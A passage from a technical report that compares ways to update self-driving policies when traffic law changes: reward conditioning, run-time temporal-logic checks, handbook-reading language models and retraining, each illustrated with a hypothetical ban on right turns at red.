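5. Training makes the policy imitate the successful retry while it receives the weights that it will have on the road.

Wei and colleagues tested the result on BehaviorBench, the benchmark from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, using 1,000 situations with a lot of interaction and eight kinds of surrounding traffic. A drive scores 0 if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and lane position. The table gives the average score out of 100, followed by the share of drives in which the car caused a collision.

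| Setting on the road | Before extra training | After ordinary self-play | After CounterPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5, 3.8% | 58.7, 2.2% | 66.6, 2.6% |
| Halfway | 64.2, 4.0% | 64.7, 2.8% | 73.6, 1.8% |
| Aggressive | 69.9, 4.4% | 69.5, 3.1% | 73.6, 1.9% |

The middle column of scores barely differs from the first, so another billion steps of ordinary training helped only with collisions. CounterPlay raised the score at every setting. When Wei and colleagues had it retry failures without changing the weights, the score at the normal setting reached only 59.8, so most of the gain depended on trying other styles.

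Only the reward weights differ between the rows of the first column, so the column also shows the effect of reward conditioning alone. Changing the weights from normal to aggressive raised the score by 11 points and caused a few more collisions. This is direct evidence that a developer can change the balance between existing aims in a policy that is already trained.

The company would need to change CounterPlay before using it under the ban. Its drives last about nine seconds, and each car's goal comes from a recorded drive, so, as with DriveRL, a goal may lie beyond a turn that is now illegal. If a car waited lawfully and ran out of time, CounterPlay would treat the drive as a failure and try to repair it. A retry that turns on red would reach the goal sooner and might harm nobody. Because the ranking does not account for traffic law, the program could accept the illegal turn and train the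 policy to make it. The company would have to reject unlawful retries and replace goals that depend on an illegal turn.

Training with CounterPlay also changes how the policy drives at a given setting. At the normal setting, it sometimes drives in ways it previously did only at the aggressive setting. A company that had approved the normal setting would have to test it again.

### A term that training never included

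Suppose the company's policy was trained with a penalty for running red lights, whose weight was drawn between 0 and 1 for each simulated driver. Since right turns on red were legal, the reward exempted them. When they are banned, a developer can set the weight to 1, but the penalty still applies only to cars going straight or turning left. No setting of any weight corresponds to "do not turn right on red", because no simulated driver was ever penalized for doing so.

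Adding an input to the network after training doesn't help, because training never adjusted that input's connections to the rest of the network. A value placed there would either have no effect or disturb the driving in arbitrary ways. The policy that Xiong and colleagues trained is even further from obeying the ban, because its reward has no term for red lights.

A policy may also have the needed weight but have been trained on too narrow a range of values for it. Suppose the policy loses 1 point for each second of delay, and training sampled penalties between 0 and 30 for a right turn on red. To prevent the turn at a 60-second light, the developer would have to set the penalty to at least 60. The network never received a penalty that large in training, so it might respond as it does to 30, or unpredictably.

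The company could prepare by including the ban in training as an optional rule before any city adopts it. Half of the simulated drivers would face a large penalty for turning right on red and half would face none, and each would receive an input indicating which case applies. On the day the ban takes effect, a developer would change the input. It could also change whenever a car enters or leaves the affected area.

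Liu and colleagues object that a policy with laws as inputs needs abundant training data under different laws, works only for laws of certain forms, and cannot handle a law issued later. Self-play weakens the first objection, since a simulator can produce driving under any rule that a developer can score. The last objection still holds. A developer could anticipate a ban on turns on red, because many cities already have one, but could not prepare an input for a rule that no one had thought of. Ten optional rules also allow 1,024 combinations, and the developer would have to check at least those in which the rules affect one another.

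Training with optional rules would also let the policy practise among cars that obey the ban and cars that ignore it. The policy would not be told which is which, because each driver observes only its own settings. Real traffic is likely to contain both kinds of car in the months after a ban begins.

### Checking a plan before the car follows it

Liu and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and add a program that checks its plans. The policy, which they call "law-innocent", learned some ordinary laws, such as obeying traffic lights, but never encountered the law that is about to change. The system has three other parts: a formula for the new law, a *forecaster* that tests plans against it, and a backup planner that takes over when the policy's plan would break the law.

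The formula is written in temporal logic. For the lanes that Beijing reserved during the 2022 Winter Olympics, it is

always ¬(car is in the reserved lane ∧ car is not an authorised vehicle)

For returning to the original lane after overtaking, it is

always (car crosses back into the right lane ⇒ (right indicator has been on for at least 3 seconds ∧ gap to the overtaken vehicle > safe distance))

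The second formula needs a history of the drive, because one moment does not show how long the indicator has been on. A person has to write both formulas and choose the safe distance.

The forecaster can prevent a violation only if it detects one in advance. An ordinary driving policy might output a steering angle for the next tenth of a second, which is too short a period to check against most laws. Liu and colleagues therefore made each action a target position, defined by a lane (left, current or right) and an acceleration. Software draws a smooth curve from the car's position and velocity to the target. The forecaster combines this curve with a prediction of what other road users will do, then evaluates the formula over the whole curve.

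If the policy's path would break the law, the backup planner samples several other targets and draws a curve to each. It discards the unsafe curves and the unlawful ones, and chooses the best of those left according to a cost such as smoothness. The system then decides as follows:

| Policy's path | Backup's path | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Not needed | Follows the policy |
| Unlawful | Lawful | Follows the backup planner |
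| Unlawful | Unlawful | Continues to the last lawful target |

The third row relies on a stored target, which the system updates whenever either planner has a lawful path. When neither has one, the car keeps heading for the last stored target.

Liu and colleagues argue that this always keeps the car lawful, provided the backup planner can still comply from the end of every stored path. They found it intractable to calculate every position that meets this condition, so they end each path in a lane, at a legal speed and with no sideways motion, a rule of thumb that works for most laws.

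That rule of thumb is not enough for a red light. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 5 metres before the stop line, can be in its lane, moving straight and within the speed limit. But if it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so no backup planner could stop it before the line. The check would also have to require that the car be at least its stopping distance from the line, and it would have to cover a long enough period ahead. A one-second forecast would detect the violation only when this car was 10 metres from the line, too late for it to stop at that braking rate.

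### A reserved lane and an overtaking gap

Liu and colleagues tried the method in two CARLA scenes. In the first, the car was behind a slower vehicle on a three-lane road whose leftmost lane was reserved for Olympic traffic. The policy usually overtook on the left, and without the check it entered the reserved lane. With the check, the forecaster rejected that path. The backup planner then sampled eight others, discarded the illegal and unsafe ones, and chose the remaining path that stayed closest to the recommended speed. The car moved into the right lane and passed.

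The second scene began with the car about to return to its lane after pulling out to overtake. The researchers tried the fixed gap of 12 metres, the gap that shrinks as the difference in speed grows, and the larger of the two, changing only the formula each time. At a speed difference of 6 metres per second, the shrinking gap is only 9 metres, while the third version still requires 12. Under all three, the policy tried to return when it was safe but not yet legal, and the backup planner kept the car going straight until the gap was large enough.

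These scenes show the mechanism working with a new condition and a new threshold, but they are demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues report no success rates. Each scene tested one law and contained one other vehicle. The forecaster also received that vehicle's true future movements, which a real car would have to predict. A prediction error could make the system approve a path that turns out to be illegal, or reject every path when one was legal.

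### The check at a red light

The ban on turning right on red suits this method well. Drivers already have to stop before making that turn, so the old policy stops the car at the line. From then on, the policy proposes the turn, the forecaster rejects it, and the backup planner keeps the car stopped. When the light turns green, the policy's path becomes lawful and the car follows it. Liu and colleagues expect the backup planner to be worse than the policy in complex traffic, but here it only has to keep the car still.

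Other rules would require more of the backup planner. If a city closed a lane that the policy used constantly, the planner would have to do much of the driving there, including merging in dense traffic. The policy would not learn to avoid such conflicts and might keep entering the lane that leads to the closure, since its training gives it no reason to choose another one earlier.

A check can also only stop a policy from doing something; it cannot make the policy do anything new. If the city later lifted the ban, a policy trained to wait would go on waiting. Its plans would all be lawful, so the forecaster would never trigger the backup planner. Similarly, a policy trained to stay out of a bus lane would still stay out after the city opened the lane to ordinary cars. A check does make temporary prohibitions easy to reverse, though. When the Olympics end, the company deletes the formula, and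 the policy uses the lane as before.

People other than lawmakers could write formulas for the same check. A nervous passenger might ask the car never to turn right on red, even where it is legal. The company could safely accept such rules if they only add restrictions. It would have to test passengers' rules before the car used them, and reject any that removed a legal restriction or made the car stop where stopping is dangerous.

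### Revising a plan from the driver's handbook

Someone has to write a formula before a forecaster can use it. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid formulas by having a language model apply the text of the local driver's handbook. They developed their system, LLaDA, for tourists and for automated vehicles that move between places, but a law that changes on a certain date poses the same problem.

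LLaDA receives four pieces of text: the original plan, the local handbook, a description of the scene and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reads the plan and the description of the unexpected event and picks one or two keywords. Software then finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain those keywords. Finally, GPT-4 reads those paragraphs and rewrites the plan.

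One of LLaDA's published examples closely resembles the invented ban. A driver from San Francisco plans to turn right on red in New York City, where this is generally illegal, and LLaDA changes the plan to waiting unless a sign permits the turn. For a New York driver in San Francisco, the new plan is to stop completely, give way to pedestrians and turn if no sign prohibits it. This second plan removes a restriction, which a check like the one in Liu and colleagues' system cannot do.

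Li and colleagues evaluated the advice by showing 24 people eight cases with the relevant local law. About 70% of the answers said that the instruction strictly followed the law, and about 83% rated it very or extremely helpful, so people found some instructions helpful without being sure they were lawful. The participants were mostly American drivers, not experts in the traffic codes concerned, so the 70% figure measures how lawful the advice seemed to them.

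A separate safety test covered stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians, with 50 examples of each. The researchers counted no dangerous instructions, but with so few examples the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% in each situation. For red lights, they accepted any advice to stop or wait for green, so the test does not show whether LLaDA can tell places that allow turns on red from places that don't.

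Li and colleagues also connected LLaDA to GPT-Driver, a planner that uses a language model to produce paths. They trained the planner on driving in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it in Boston. With LLaDA's guidelines, its average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains are too small to be strong evidence that the guidelines help. The test was also poorly suited to judging whether the planner follows local traffic rules, because a path can be a few centimetres closer to a human's without being any more lawful.

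Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system is too slow to run while a car is driving. It also depends on an accurate description of the scene. The keyword search could miss the ban if it appears in a handbook paragraph about "signalised intersections" that does not contain the word "right". A state's handbook may also leave out a city ordinance, in which case the company would have to supply the ordinance.

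Newer language models may be faster and more reliable, but the company doesn't need to run one in the car. A language model could read the new ordinance once, before it takes effect, and draft a formula for a person to correct. The slow, error-prone step would happen in an office, and the forecaster would apply the corrected formula on the road.

### What it costs to train again

Later work reports training costs and times that were not available when Liu and colleagues argued against retraining in 2022. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate that Gigaflow's simulation and training cost under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud rates, or less than $8,000 for the full ten-day run of 1.6 billion kilometres. Xiong and colleagues needed only 10 hours on eight graphics processors to transfer their trained teacher's driving to a camera-based policy.

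The price of computing is no longer a good reason to avoid retraining policies trained in this way. Time is still a reason when a rule takes effect tomorrow or lasts for a weekend, but Atlanta's long notice would have allowed dozens of training runs.

Starting from the old policy could shorten the work further. Gigaflow's simulator can run the billion extra steps that CounterPlay used in about 14 minutes. Wei and colleagues did not add a new reward term, so their result does not show how many steps a policy would need to learn the ban. The old policy's frequent turns on red should help, because it would encounter the new penalty from the first minutes of training.

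Testing is probably the larger burden. Retraining adjusts the whole network, so it may change the policy's behavior in situations unrelated to red lights. After CounterPlay's extra training, the policy failed 4.9% of the difficult tasks it had previously completed. After the same number of steps of ordinary self-play, with the objective unchanged, it failed 3.7% of them. A company that retrained for the ban would therefore have to repeat its tests of merging, overtaking and everything else. A run-time check leaves the network unchanged, so most of the new tests can focus on situations in which the check intervenes.

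In return, a retrained policy can plan around the rule. It may learn to slow down earlier for a red light, since hurrying to the line no longer saves time, or to leave room for a driver behind who expects it to turn. A policy under a run-time check drives as it did before until the forecaster rejects a plan. The company could use the check from the first day and add the retrained policy once testing is complete. Keeping the check afterwards would also catch violations that the new reward had failed to prevent.

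### Few tests of a changing law

Little research appears to address how to change a trained policy when traffic law changes. Liu and colleagues' two scenes, from 2022, are still the most direct test described here. Later work, such as Jian and colleagues', has concentrated instead on extracting requirements from legal text. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues call it "daunting" to encode even one jurisdiction's full traffic code and keep it up to date as laws change. They expect people will have to check the translations, because no language model yet guarantees a correct interpretation.

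None of the experiments compared reward conditioning, run-time checks, handbook text and retraining on the same rule change. They also used different measures, so the best available comparison relies on a few tests and a lot of reasoning.

### Four versions of the right-turn rule

A city could change its rule on right turns at red in any of the four ways that the report distinguished at the start:

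- New balance: the turn stays legal, but the car should accept more delay to avoid tight gaps.
- New threshold: the car must stand still for three seconds before it turns.
- New condition: the city bans the turn at every traffic light.
- Unperceived fact: the ban applies only where a sign says so, and the car cannot read signs.

In the table, "tested" means that researchers tried a comparable change, and "reasoned" means that the entry follows only from how the method works.

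| Change | Reward conditioning | Run-time check | Handbook text | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New balance | Change the weights (tested) | Little use, as nothing is prohibited (reasoned) | Little use, as the text gives no weights (reasoned) | Change the weights (tested) |
| New threshold | Works if the number was an input in training (tested) | Change the number in the formula (tested) | Can find the number, but a planner must apply it (reasoned) | Change the number (reasoned) |
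| New condition | Fails unless training included the ban (reasoned) | Add a formula, and the backup planner waits (tested) | Can advise waiting (tested) | Add a term (tested) |
| Unperceived fact | Fails (reasoned) | Fails (reasoned) | Fails unless the scene description mentions the sign (reasoned) | Fails until the policy's input includes signs (reasoned) |

The evidence for the tested entries varies in strength. Thousands of simulated drives in CounterPlay's benchmark support reward conditioning for a new balance. The ZTRS experiment, in which the same recordings produced different driving under different rewards, supports retraining for the same change. The threshold entry for reward conditioning extends Sisask and colleagues' finding about lane position to a waiting time. Both tested entries for the run-time check come from Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, which used one other vehicle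 and perfect prediction.

The closest evidence on retraining for a new condition is Xiaomi's red-light objective, which removed just under half of the violations. A company therefore has to choose between a method that was only partly successful in a large test and another that succeeded in a very small test. Only LLaDA's entry comes from an example about turning right on red, and its output was a sentence of advice that no car had to follow.
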